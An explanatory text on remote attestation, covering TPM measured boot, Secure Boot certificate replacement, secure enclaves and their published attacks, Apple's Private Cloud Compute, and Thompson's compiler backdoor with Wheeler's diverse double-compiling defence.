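All of this depends on the first program, the firmware that takes the first measurement. If the intruder had replaced that firmware, the replacement could send 20 while starting the altered loader, and the register would end at 31.

A TPM can also use its registers locally, releasing a key only when they hold particular values. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, normally protects its key this way. If someone changes the start-up software, the TPM withholds the key and the user has to enter a recovery code.

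### An attestation from start to finish

In an invented example, a hospital wants to send patient records to a server run by a company called Birch Hosting, but only if the server started approved software. The hospital uses a verifier, a service that examines the server's report. The first three steps happen once, and the rest happen at every check:

1. *Endorsement key.* At the factory, the TPM derives a key pair from a secret seed. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that this public key belongs to a genuine TPM.
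2. *Attestation key.* Birch has the TPM create a second key pair for signing reports. Every genuine report starts with a fixed marker, and the TPM does not let this key sign outside data that starts the same way, so Birch can't use it to sign a forged report.
3. *Certificate for the attestation key.* A CA encrypts a random secret so that only the TPM with the endorsement key can recover it, and ties the secret to the attestation key. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds both keys. Birch sends the secret back, and the CA signs a certificate for the attestation key.
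4. *Challenge.* The verifier sends the server a fresh random number, here 58.
5. *Quote.* The TPM signs the number 58 together with the register value, 31. This signed report is a quote.
6. *Event log.* The server sends the quote, the certificate and its event log, which lists the measurements in order: 20, then 35.
7. *Signature and freshness.* The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the number. A quote that Birch recorded last month would contain a different number.
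8. *Replay.* The verifier repeats the register arithmetic from the log, gets 60 and then 31, and finds that 31 matches the quote.
9. *Reference values.* The verifier compares 20 and 35 with a list of the hashes of approved software, known as reference values. Both are on the list, so the hospital sends the records.

If the server had started the altered loader, the quote would contain 37. Birch could send a false log listing 20 and 35, but replaying it would give 31, and the mismatch would show that the log was false. An accurate log would pass the replay, but it would list 21, which is not an approved hash.

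The second key pair protects the owner's privacy. An endorsement key identifies one TPM, so organisations that received reports signed with it could combine their records about the owner. A CA can instead certify that an attestation key is in a genuine TPM without identifying which one. Anyone writing a verifier should follow the current edition of the standard, which the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* dates to March 2026.

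Keeping the reference values up to date takes the most work. Suppose Birch's servers use any of 12 firmware versions, 5 boot loaders and 8 operating system builds. There are 12 × 5 × 8 = 480 possible final register values, but with the event log the verifier needs only 12 + 5 + 8 = 25 hashes, one for each component version. Each update still adds a hash, and a server that installs an update before its hash is on the list will fail verification.

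A verifier can instead accept anything signed by certain companies, provided the machine records who signed each program. The verifier's list then rarely changes, but old versions with known flaws are still accepted. The Trusted Computing Group notes that withdrawing approval of a particular program often requires the machine to record both the program's signer and its hash.

### Who relies on whom

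The internet standards body IETF has given names to the parties in such a check. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, covers attestation in general, including the kind that secure enclaves produce. In the hospital example, the roles are:

| Role | Who has it | What others rely on it for |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Birch's server | Its hardware roots must measure, store and report correctly; the other software is under examination |
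| Endorser | The makers of the TPM and the server | Vouching truthfully that the TPM is genuine and sits in this server |
| Reference value provider | The makers of the firmware and operating system | Supplying correct, current hashes |
| Verifier | The service that the hospital uses | Examining the evidence competently and honestly |
| Verifier owner | The company running that service | Setting sound rules for which evidence passes |
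| Relying party | The hospital's records system | Keeping confidential whatever it learns about the server |
| Relying party owner | The hospital | Choosing the verifier and deciding which results are good enough |

The roles are separate because few relying parties could appraise evidence themselves. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2024), a draft format for reference values, calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to do so. Birkholz and Fossati (2026) explain in a draft on endorsements that the verifier typically needs endorsements and reference values from others. The hospital therefore relies on at least four organisations before it sends any records, and it has no contract with most of them.

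The standard describes two routes for the evidence. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and forwards that result to the hospital. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the hospital, which forwards it to the verifier. With the passport model, the verifier does not have to handle every request, but the hospital depends on a result that may be hours old.

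One organisation can hold several roles. If Birch also ran the verifier, it could forge a result as easily as it could lie about its own server, so the signatures would add little assurance. Someone judging an attestation scheme should therefore list who holds each role and check whether any organisation is examining itself.

### What a quote leaves open

A quote identifies the software a server started but doesn't show whether that software is secure. If the operating system has an undiscovered flaw, the quote is correct and the hash matches the reference value, but the server is vulnerable. After someone finds the flaw, the reference value stays on the list until the provider withdraws it. Attestation can speed up the response, because the hospital can withdraw a hash and immediately stop sending records to every server that started that version.

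The measurement describes a program as it was before it ran. An intruder who takes over the running operating system through a flaw changes what is in memory, but the register still holds the hash of the original file. Linux can extend the record by measuring programs as they are opened after boot, which catches a replaced file but misses a change made only in memory. A quote also includes a count of restarts, so a verifier can tell whether the machine restarted between two checks, but not what happened to the running software in between.

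Attestation covers data and settings only if a program measures them. If the administrator password is stored outside the measured files, a database with an empty password produces the same hash as a well-configured one. A quote for a whole machine can also cover hundreds of items, and the verifier has to judge them all. Enclave attestation covers only one isolated program, so the verifier has fewer items to judge.

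### Four assumptions that failed

A quote is worthless if an outsider can work out the TPM's private key. In October 2017 Matus Nemec and colleagues, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, disclosed a flaw in chips made by Infineon, including TPMs. Their attack, ROCA, exploited the software library that generated the chips' RSA keys. The library picked primes with a special structure, which left far fewer possibilities than random primes would have. As with eMudhra's weak keys, the signatures were valid and ordinary tests did not reveal the flaw.

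The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about 141 years on one processor core, or about 51 days on 1,000 cores. This was too expensive for mass use but affordable against a valuable target. Estonia suspended the certificates on some 760,000 identity cards with affected chips. The library had been in use since at least 2012. Chips that used it had passed recognised security evaluations, even though anyone who knew what to look for could spot the flaw in the public keys.

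TPM-Fail, published in November 2019 by Daniel Moghimi, Berk Sunar, Thomas Eisenbarth and Nadia Heninger, showed that an attacker could learn private keys from some TPMs even though the keys never left the TPM. Each elliptic-curve signature uses a new secret number, and on these TPMs the time taken to sign depended slightly on that number. By timing many signatures, the researchers recovered private keys. The attack worked on a separate chip from STMicroelectronics and on Intel's firmware TPM, which runs in a protected part of the computer's own hardware. The researchers recovered a key from the Intel product in minutes when they ran software on the same machine, and in about five hours over a network. Both companies released fixes that made the signing time independent of the secret number. Owners also had to replace any key that might have leaked, because the fixes did not protect keys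 that had already been copied.

PKfail resulted from how computer manufacturers handled firmware keys, not from a fault in the chips. Manufacturers buy much of their firmware from specialist suppliers, and one of these, American Megatrends, supplied its firmware with a sample Platform Key for testing, whose certificate had "DO NOT TRUST" in its name. Manufacturers were supposed to replace it with their own key, but in July 2024 the security company Binarly reported that hundreds of products from well-known brands had been sold with test keys in place. The earliest affected firmware dated from 2012. The private half of one test key had also appeared in a public code repository. Because the Platform Key sits at the top of the Secure Boot hierarchy, anyone who has that private key and can change an affected machine's firmware settings can authorise their own software. Maruccia, in *Windows Secure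 Boot certificates are expiring after more than 15 years*, counts PKfail among several serious faults in Secure Boot's history.

Measured boot is a partial check on this mistake. PCs normally record their Secure Boot keys in register 7, so a verifier can check those log entries for a test key and reject the machine. But someone has to add test keys to the verifier's rules first, and few people seem to have looked for them in twelve years.

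In a cuckoo attack, which Bryan Parno described in 2008 in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, the verifier receives a genuine quote, signed with an uncompromised key, from the wrong machine. Malware on the user's computer forwards the challenge to a second computer, which the attacker owns and which started approved software. The second computer's TPM signs a quote, and the malware passes it back. The certificate, signature, random number and event log all pass the verifier's checks, because none of them shows whether the quote came from the computer on the user's desk.

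Parno considered ways for the user to learn which TPM is in the machine, such as having the manufacturer print a code on the case. An organisation can record each TPM's endorsement key when a computer arrives and accept quotes only from recorded keys. The manufacturer's platform certificate helps by tying a particular TPM to a particular computer. For a remote server, the hospital can encrypt the records to a key that the attested TPM holds. Only the machine that produced the quote can then read them, so the hospital does not need proof of where the server is.

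### Replacing the 2011 Secure Boot certificates

Almost every Windows PC sold since 2012 had the same Microsoft certificates in its firmware, and they expired in 2026:

| 2011 certificate | Expiry | What it is for | Replacement from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June 2026 | Signing changes to the DB and DBX | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June 2026 | Signing other companies' boot loaders and the firmware on add-in cards | Two certificates, one for each purpose |
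| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October 2026 | Signing the Windows boot loader | Windows UEFI CA |

Splitting the middle certificate in two reduces what a machine has to trust. A server with a signed network card can now accept the card's firmware without also accepting every other company's boot loader.

The expiry did not stop PCs from starting, because Secure Boot firmware generally ignores a certificate's dates. In May, a Microsoft engineer had called the dates "hard deadlines" (Microsoft, 2026). Two weeks later, another told administrators that 24 June was not a hard stop, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft answers what you must do as Windows 11 Secure Boot deadline* (2026). The two engineers were describing different effects of the expiry. Updates that Microsoft had already signed still install, including the one that delivers the new certificates. But since June, Microsoft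 has been unable to sign new entries for the disallowed list with the old key. A PC without the new key can miss those entries, so it becomes less secure with each newly discovered flaw in a boot loader.

Microsoft began replacing the certificates in 2024 and called the work one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts in the Windows ecosystem (Help Net Security, *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices*, 2026). The process was slow because Microsoft does not control the firmware. Adding a new Key Enrollment Key requires authorisation with the Platform Key, which the manufacturer holds, and each model's firmware handles the change differently. Microsoft therefore grouped machines by model, firmware version and firmware date, and sent the certificates automatically only to groups in which enough earlier installations had succeeded. It extended the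 rollout to all eligible PCs hours before the first certificate expired (Windows Latest, *Windows 11 Secure Boot update released to all, hours ahead of expiry*, 2026).

PCs from several manufacturers had problems. Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits it can't fix Windows 11 Secure Boot problems* (2026) describes a journalist's tests on 10 to 15 PCs. Some ASUS boards would not accept the disallowed list unless he temporarily turned off Secure Boot, and he gave up on one ASRock board and replaced it. HP had a more serious problem. Its April 2026 firmware updates could corrupt the measurements in register 7, which BitLocker's key depends on. The TPM then did not release the key, and the PC asked for the recovery code at every restart. An administrator with more than 7,000 HP laptops reported in July that this still happened with the latest firmware, and that reverting to the previous version fixed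 it on the model he tested.

In July Microsoft paused the update on combinations of device and firmware with known problems. *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (Windows Latest, 2026) reports that Microsoft did not name the affected models, and that some needed firmware that did not exist yet. According to *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins, 2026), some older machines may never be able to install the certificates because their manufacturers no longer support them. Dell excluded platforms whose service life ended before 2026, and HP excluded business PCs from 2018 and earlier. Windows 10 machines outside Microsoft's extended update programme do not get the update either.

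A PC that merely missed the dates because it sat in a cupboard for months still receives the new certificates when it next connects to Windows Update, Microsoft told administrators at the event covered in Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026). The rollout was still proceeding in stages when the last of the old certificates expired on 19 October, according to Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot*.

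Most supported PCs seem to have made the change without their owners noticing, which is a fair result for a root built into so many different devices. But the replacement took more than two years, even though the expiry date had been known since 2011 and no key had been stolen. Browser makers, by comparison, can block a certificate within hours. If someone had stolen one of Microsoft's Secure Boot keys, the same firmware faults would have delayed an emergency replacement, and the excluded PCs would have kept accepting whatever the thief signed.

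## Attesting one program on someone else's computer with a secure enclave

The hospital learned from the quote which software Birch's server had started, but Birch's administrators could still read the patient records in the server's memory. A secure enclave is designed to prevent this: the processor isolates one program, or one virtual machine, from everything else on the computer, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter it. The processor's maker also provides a way to sign a report of what the enclave contains, so that a remote party can check the report before sending any data.

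*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes this as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. Here Birch runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and the hospital controls the data. The hospital relies less on Birch's software and staff, and more on the manufacturer. Birch can still switch the server off, because an enclave does not guarantee that the program keeps running.

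The processor isolates the enclave in two ways. It blocks other software, including the hypervisor (the program that runs a server's virtual machines), from accessing the enclave's memory. It also encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to the separate memory chips, using a key that stays inside the processor.

### What each design isolates

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, isolate part of a single program. The developer has to separate the code that handles secrets from the rest, but the user then has to trust very little software. Newer designs isolate a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Existing programs can run inside the virtual machine with few changes, but any flaw in its operating system is also inside the protected area.

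| Design | What it isolates | Whom the user still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | Intel; the author of the isolated code |
| Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) | A virtual machine | Intel, including the SGX enclaves that sign its reports; the authors of everything in the virtual machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) | A virtual machine | AMD, including the firmware of its security processor; the authors of everything in the virtual machine |
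| Nvidia confidential computing | Work on a graphics processor (GPU) | Nvidia; the maker of the main processor; the authors of everything in the virtual machine that uses the GPU |

In all four designs, the user also relies on whoever has physical access to the server.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) summarises the three stages of AMD's design. The first version encrypted a virtual machine's memory, and the second also encrypted the contents of the processor's registers. A malicious hypervisor could still rearrange the encrypted memory or put old contents back, so the third, SEV-SNP, added a table recording which virtual machine owns each page of memory.

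According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), a TDX report covers the virtual machine's initial state and has four more registers for software that loads later, while an SEV-SNP report covers only the launch. Some cloud companies also put their own layer, called a paravisor, inside the customer's virtual machine. A customer can work out the paravisor's expected hash only if the company publishes the source code, which Microsoft Azure did not always do.

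### From a secret in the chip to Intel's root certificate

If the hospital rents a TDX virtual machine from Birch, the attestation works as follows:

1. *Fused secrets.* Intel builds two secret keys into the processor. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* explains that attestation depends on one of them, the root provisioning key. The other lets an enclave encrypt data that only the same chip can read back.
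2. *Provisioning key.* A small enclave written and signed by Intel derives a second key from the chip's secret and the version numbers of its security firmware. Its full name is the provisioning certification key.
3. *Intel's certificate.* Intel issues a certificate for the public half of the provisioning key. The chain above it ends at Intel's own root certificate.
4. *Attestation key.* Another Intel enclave, the quoting enclave, creates a key pair for signing reports. The first enclave uses the provisioning key to certify it.
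5. *Quote.* The processor measures the virtual machine as it starts. The virtual machine adds 64 bytes of its own choice, such as a hash of the hospital's random number and of a public key it has just created. The quoting enclave signs the measurement and the 64 bytes together.
6. *Verification.* The hospital's verifier works down from Intel's root certificate to the provisioning key, the attestation key and the quote, then compares the measurement with its reference value. It also checks Intel's revocation list and whether the firmware is current, a status that Intel calls UpToDate.
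7. *Use.* The hospital encrypts the records with the public key named in the quote.

AMD's chain is shorter. A security processor built into the chip signs the report with a key derived from a secret seed, and the certificates end at AMD's root key.

### Why a GPU needs the processor's enclave

Large AI models usually run on GPUs. An Nvidia GPU with confidential computing has its own key, certified by Nvidia, and signs a report on its firmware and settings. A program in the virtual machine checks this report and sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU. The hospital then receives the GPU's report along with the processor's quote.

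The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU produced it, but doesn't show that this GPU is processing the hospital's records. The hospital relies on the program in the virtual machine to check this, and it trusts that program because of the processor's quote. Someone who can forge the quote can therefore pair it with a real report from any GPU.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues demonstrated this by passing Nvidia's checks with a report from a GPU in another computer while running the work without any protection. They tested the attack on a tool for hosting notebooks (documents that mix text and code) and a chat interface for a language model. They told SecurityWeek that the GPU's attestation relies on the processor's virtual machine as its trust anchor. A newer GPU therefore doesn't fix a weakness there.

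### Renewing keys after a flaw

In August 2018 Jo Van Bulck and colleagues disclosed Foreshadow, a flaw in Intel's processors. To save time, a processor starts work before it has checked whether a program may see the data involved, and discards the results if the check fails. Contrary to what SGX's designers had assumed, the discarded work left usable traces in the processor's cache. The researchers used them to read secrets out of enclaves, including the attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave.

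Intel repaired this by changing the firmware. Updated machines received new attestation keys, so verifiers could refuse the old ones. Intel calls this process TCB Recovery, after the trusted computing base, the set of components that security depends on. Updates can change firmware and software, but not the processor's logic.

AMD ties keys to firmware versions with a series of hashes. In a toy version, the chip's secret seed is 5, and the "hash" squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by 97:

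| Firmware version | Calculation | Value that the firmware receives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (newest) | 5² = 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 25² = 625 | 43 |
| 2 | 43² = 1,849 | 6 |
| 1 (oldest) | 6² = 36 | 36 |

An intruder who breaks into version 2 learns the value 6, and can calculate 36 from it and sign reports as version 1. With a real hash, the intruder could not work back to 43, the value for version 3, so after an update to version 3, a verifier that accepts only version 3 is safe from this intruder. The seed, 5, must stay secret, because anyone who has it can calculate every row.

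Shen and Qin obtained the seed on Milan, the first generation of AMD's server processors with SEV-SNP. They first used a flaw from a 2021 AMD security bulletin to run their own code on the security processor. The chip blocks software from reading the seed but not from altering it, and they were able to work out the seed by altering it. With the seed they could forge reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not written yet. The attack needs no physical access, only the control that a server's owner has over its software. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against an owner with that control. A relying party that accepts Milan processors therefore has to trust the server's owner not to forge reports, whatever firmware version a report shows. Shen and Qin tested only Milan, so their result doesn't show that later generations have the same fault.

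Firmware updates could fix two other flaws that researchers disclosed in 2026. The first, StackWarp, let a malicious host divert a program inside a protected virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD had released updates for it in July and October 2025, before the disclosure in January. The second, Fabricked, arose because AMD's security processor relied on the motherboard's firmware to lock certain memory settings, although AMD's own threat model treats that firmware as untrusted. A cloud company could leave the settings unlocked, read protected memory and forge attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack worked every time. AMD's advisory listed firmware updates for three processor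 generations.

An update protects a relying party only if that party refuses machines without it. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a survey of SGX attacks, reports that PowerDVD, a Blu-ray player program, kept accepting outdated machines because its makers could not expect customers to update their firmware. The researchers took attestation keys from one such machine, which gave them a way to get the keys that protect the discs. Anyone setting a verifier's rules can use Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* to look up the update each processor needs for each flaw.

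### A provisioning key from a fully updated machine

Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed TEE.fail in October 2025 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. The name refers to "trusted execution environment" (TEE), another term for an enclave. The researchers placed a device between an Intel server's processor and its memory to observe the encrypted traffic. They used second-hand parts and spent less than $1,000 on the equipment, which an earlier paper had estimated would cost about $170,000.

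The encryption on these servers is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer who sees the encrypted values 7c, e1 and 7c written to one address can tell, without the key, that the first and third pieces of data were equal. The researchers recovered a provisioning key by matching values this way while an enclave was signing. The machine had all of Intel's updates and the status UpToDate.

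The first SGX processors, made for personal computers, detected altered or outdated contents in protected memory using a tree of hashes and counters, much like the tree in a certificate log. The tree's overhead grows with the amount of memory it covers. According to Chuang and colleagues, switching to simpler encryption raised the maximum protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Intel had good reason to switch, since virtual machines need that much memory, but the change left servers less well protected than the earlier PCs.

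### Why one leaked key harms people who never used the machine

A provisioning key certifies attestation keys. Someone who steals a provisioning key can create an attestation key on any computer, certify it, and use it to sign a quote containing any measurement, including that of the hospital's approved program. The verifier finds an unbroken chain to Intel's root certificate. If the thief can also divert the hospital's connection, the hospital sends its records to an ordinary computer that the thief controls, even though Birch's own server has not been compromised.

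The theft could lead a relying party to accept an impostor, but it does not expose data already inside other machines' enclaves. The risk of accepting an impostor grows with the number of chips the relying party accepts. If, hypothetically, each chip independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of having lost its key, a service that accepts 10,000 chips would face a 1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 63%, chance that at least one key had been lost. If the service accepted only its own 20 servers, the chance would be about 0.2%.

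Some systems also share a key among all their machines. The blockchain network Secret, whose currency had a market value of $57 million, gave every validating computer the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted one machine's private key from its enclave and could use it to obtain the master key.

Intel can revoke a provisioning key that it knows has leaked. After the TEE.fail researchers built a bot that issued fake attestations with a genuine key, Intel asked verifiers to download revocation lists issued after 9 November. The sample checking tool supplied with the bot used an older, stored list, so it would keep accepting the fakes, as would any other verifier with an old list. A stolen key may never be listed if the thief keeps quiet about it.

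### The manufacturers' answer, and a cheaper attack

Neither Intel nor AMD treats TEE.fail as a flaw to repair, because both consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel published this limit in 2021 and repeated it in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations. Intel also told the researchers that no microcode update can change how the processor encrypts memory. Replacing the keys would not help for long either, because the same equipment could extract the new ones.

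This answer is reasonable for a customer of a large cloud company with guarded buildings, but it fails where the attacker owns the server. Chuang and colleagues found that many blockchain projects let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. These projects use enclaves to avoid relying on the machine's operator, so the excluded attack is the main threat to them.

Intel recommended a memory setting called cryptographic integrity as additional protection against earlier attacks of this kind. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that works even with this setting on. A device stops some writes from reaching memory, so the processor keeps using the old contents. These still decrypt correctly, and the processor does not check that they are the latest. The researchers used this to give their own virtual machine the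 measurement of a legitimate one, and Intel's software signed a report containing the false measurement.

Intel has nothing to revoke in a DDRop attack until someone identifies the machine, because the attacker doesn't steal a key. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten. The attacker must control the server's software and visit the server once, briefly, to install the device. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a technician, someone in the supply chain or an official with a court order could get that access. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's design is more limited, and that both manufacturers again consider the attack outside their threat models. Researchers behind Battering RAM, a related attack on older memory, told The Hacker News (2025) that a defence would require redesigning the memory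 encryption.

### Checking where the chip is

If security depends on who can touch the server, a relying party needs to know where the server is, and an ordinary quote doesn't show this. Several services now supply the missing information:

- Google offers a public registry of the Intel processors in its cloud. The certificate for the provisioning key contains an identifier for the machine, and Flashbots, a company that builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, now looks it up when it checks a quote.
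- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps an append-only registry that links processors to buildings. zkVerify (2025), a member, says that several members check and sign each entry.
- Intel has announced Platform Ownership Endorsements, which address physical attacks, according to Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*.
- Rezabek and colleagues combine the enclave's quote with a TPM quote from the same server, whose TPM certificate comes from the cloud company. They tested this on Google's machines.

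A registry does stop one important attack, in which a thief extracts a provisioning key from a server at home. Intel's certificate for that key contains the server's identifier, which the thief can't change without Intel's signature. The verifier doesn't find the identifier in the registry, so it rejects the quote. But if a technician extracts a key from a server in a registered data centre, the lookup succeeds, and the key can be used anywhere.

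These checks make the cloud company a second root of trust. Enclaves were supposed to reduce the customer's reliance on that company. The customer still doesn't have to trust its administrators or most of its software, but now has to trust it to guard its buildings. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. Their argument is persuasive about company policy, but weaker about a single bribed employee or a government order the company must obey.

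Even if the client knows where the chip is, its connection may end at a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into attested TLS, which adds attestation to an ordinary encrypted connection. An attacker could divert a connection from the server that the client had verified to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. Affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. The remedy for the cuckoo attack, encrypting data to a key that the attested machine holds, is therefore harder to implement than it sounds.

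### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A measurement is useful only to someone who knows what the measured program does, and a phone's owner can't examine a server's software. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, addresses this by adding a public log. In the design that Apple published in 2024, a request goes as follows:

1. Apple records the hash of each release of its server software in an append-only log, and publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it.
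2. A server starts a release. Its hardware measures the software and signs an attestation that includes a public key.
3. The phone checks the attestation and confirms that the measurement is in the log.
4. The phone encrypts the request with the keys of servers that pass, and sends it through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
5. A server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data.

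Without the log, Apple could approve a special version of the software that copies one person's requests, and that person's phone would accept it. The log prevents this unless Apple also publishes the special version's hash, where researchers can see it. As with certificates, this detects abuse only if someone inspects what is published. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools Apple released for this, including a virtual environment for running the server software. Someone also has to compare copies of the log, since Apple runs it and could show different versions to different people (a split view).

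The design also makes it harder to target one person. Apple authenticates requests without learning who sent them, so an intruder who controls one server can't easily steer a chosen user's requests to it. In a hypothetical pool of 5,000 equally busy servers, each request would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of reaching the intruder's server.

PCC originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's buildings. In June 2026 Apple announced it would extend PCC to Google's cloud, on servers with Intel processors using TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that Apple keeps complete control over the software and Apple devices accept only software Apple has approved. The servers keep their attested keys in a separate protected virtual machine that receives no outside input.

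Two additions address the weaknesses that TEE.fail exposed. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. If Apple's devices or services check attestations against this ledger, a key stolen from a server outside it is useless. For components that an attacker could use to extract user data, Apple also requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors. InfoQ (2026) concludes that compromising Intel, Nvidia or Google alone would not be enough. That is right for a stolen key or a dishonest vendor, but less certain for someone with access to the server, who could attack both chips. The borrowed GPU report in the TEE.fail demonstration also shows that two attestations add little unless they provably come from the same machine.

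Apple still approves the software, keeps the hardware ledger and writes the phone program that checks both. It has commissioned an independent audit of the system that prepares PCC servers for use, and the audit covers a step that outsiders cannot observe through the log. The servers in Google's cloud were due to receive their protections in stages during a summer preview, so a researcher who examined one in June may not have seen the finished design.

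## Checking a compiler that was built by another compiler

Apple publishes its server software so that researchers can find out which software an attested hash corresponds to. People who examine software prefer to read its source code, the text that programmers write, but the processor runs an executable, a file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code. A measurement is a hash of the executable, so reading the source is useful only if the executable came from it. Anyone who relies on that reading therefore also relies on the compiler, which is itself an executable that an earlier compiler produced.

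### A hidden entry that leaves no trace in the source

In 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell evaluated the security of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. They noted that Multics' compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so an intruder could give it a hidden entry that would survive every recompilation. They called this a "compiler trap door", according to lecture notes from NYU (2025).

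Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, made the idea famous in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics that he could no longer identify. The lecture builds the attack from three parts.

The first part is a program that prints its own complete text. It stores a piece of text and uses it twice, once as an instruction and once as a quotation. An English version from NYU is `Print this followed by its quotation: "Print this followed by its quotation"`. Anyone who obeys that line writes it again. Such a program can carry any amount of extra text and copy it along with itself.

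The second part shows that a compiler's executable can contain information that is missing from its source. The C compiler is written in C. Thompson wanted C programmers to be able to write \v for the vertical tab, a control character whose number is 11:

1. He added a rule to the compiler's source saying that \v stands for 11, and compiled it with the old compiler.
2. He installed the result as the new official compiler.
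3. He replaced the 11 in the source with \v. The old compiler would have rejected this, but the new one accepts it and fills in 11.

Every later compiler inherits the number from the one that compiled it, although the number no longer appears in the source.

The third part uses the same method to hide an attack on login, the program that checks passwords:

1. The attacker adds two rules to the compiler's source. When the compiler processes login, the login rule makes it add a secret password. When the compiler processes its own source, the copying rule makes it add both rules.
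2. The attacker compiles this source and installs the result.
3. The attacker deletes both rules from the source.
4. Someone later recompiles the clean source with the installed compiler, which puts both rules back.

The copying rule has to insert its own text, which is why the attack needs a self-reproducing program.

Thompson kept the code for his compiler backdoor, and in 2023 the programmer Russ Cox asked him for it. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) dates the code to 1975 at the latest and reports that it consists of 99 lines and a 20-line script. Cox ran it on a simulated Unix machine of that period. The unaltered compiler was 10,724 bytes and the altered one was 12,918. After installing the altered compiler, he rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source, and the secret password still let him in as administrator.

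In the 1970s, Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs to take a copy of the altered compiler. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) states that nobody ever detected the attack. According to Cox, a bug in Thompson's code made the compiler grow when it compiled itself, and the group noticed this and eventually ended up with a clean compiler. Thompson recalled that the group broke the attack without finding out what it was, which fits both accounts.

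Criminals have used the idea too. NYU cites Win32.Induc.A, a worm identified in 2009 that made the compiler for the Delphi language insert malicious code into the programs it compiled.

### What the attack proves

Thompson concluded: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." His demonstration proves something narrower, that reading the source code is not enough. Several obvious remedies fail as well:

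- Recompiling everything from source doesn't help if the compiler that does the work is corrupted.
- Examining the executable by hand is impractical for a large compiler. Thompson had also altered the disassembler, the tool that displays executables in readable form, so that it concealed the attack.
- Many compiler makers have a compiler compile itself repeatedly and check that the result stops changing. A corrupted compiler passes because it reproduces itself faithfully.

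But the attack works only as long as each new compiler is built by a corrupted one. Using a second compiler with a separate origin breaks that chain and gives the checker something to compare with the suspect compiler.

### Diverse double-compiling

In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested, in a short online post, how to use a second compiler to check the first. David A. Wheeler named the method diverse double-compiling (DDC) and gave the first public demonstration in 2005, in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. His dissertation added a formal proof and larger tests.

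Simply compiling the suspect's source with another compiler and comparing the result with the suspect doesn't work. Two honest compilers translate the same source into different instructions, and no general procedure can decide whether two different executables behave alike. Wheeler's method compiles twice, so that the final comparison is between files that should be identical. The tester needs the suspect's source and the source of its parent, the compiler that supposedly built it:

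1. Rebuild the suspect exactly as its makers say they built it. If the result differs from the suspect, some detail of the build is missing, and the tester has to find it before going on.
2. Compile the parent's source with an independent compiler. The result is called stage 1.
3. Use stage 1 to compile the suspect's source. The result is called stage 2.
4. Compare stage 2 with the suspect, bit for bit, using a tool that the suspect cannot have corrupted.

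An invented example shows why the files should match. The makers of a compiler called Willow built it with an earlier copy of Willow compiled from the same source, so the parent and the suspect have identical source. The tester's independent compiler is called Rowan. Each compiler produces machine instructions in its own style. An executable's own instructions are in the style of the compiler that translated it. If the executable is itself a compiler, its source determines the style of the instructions it produces.

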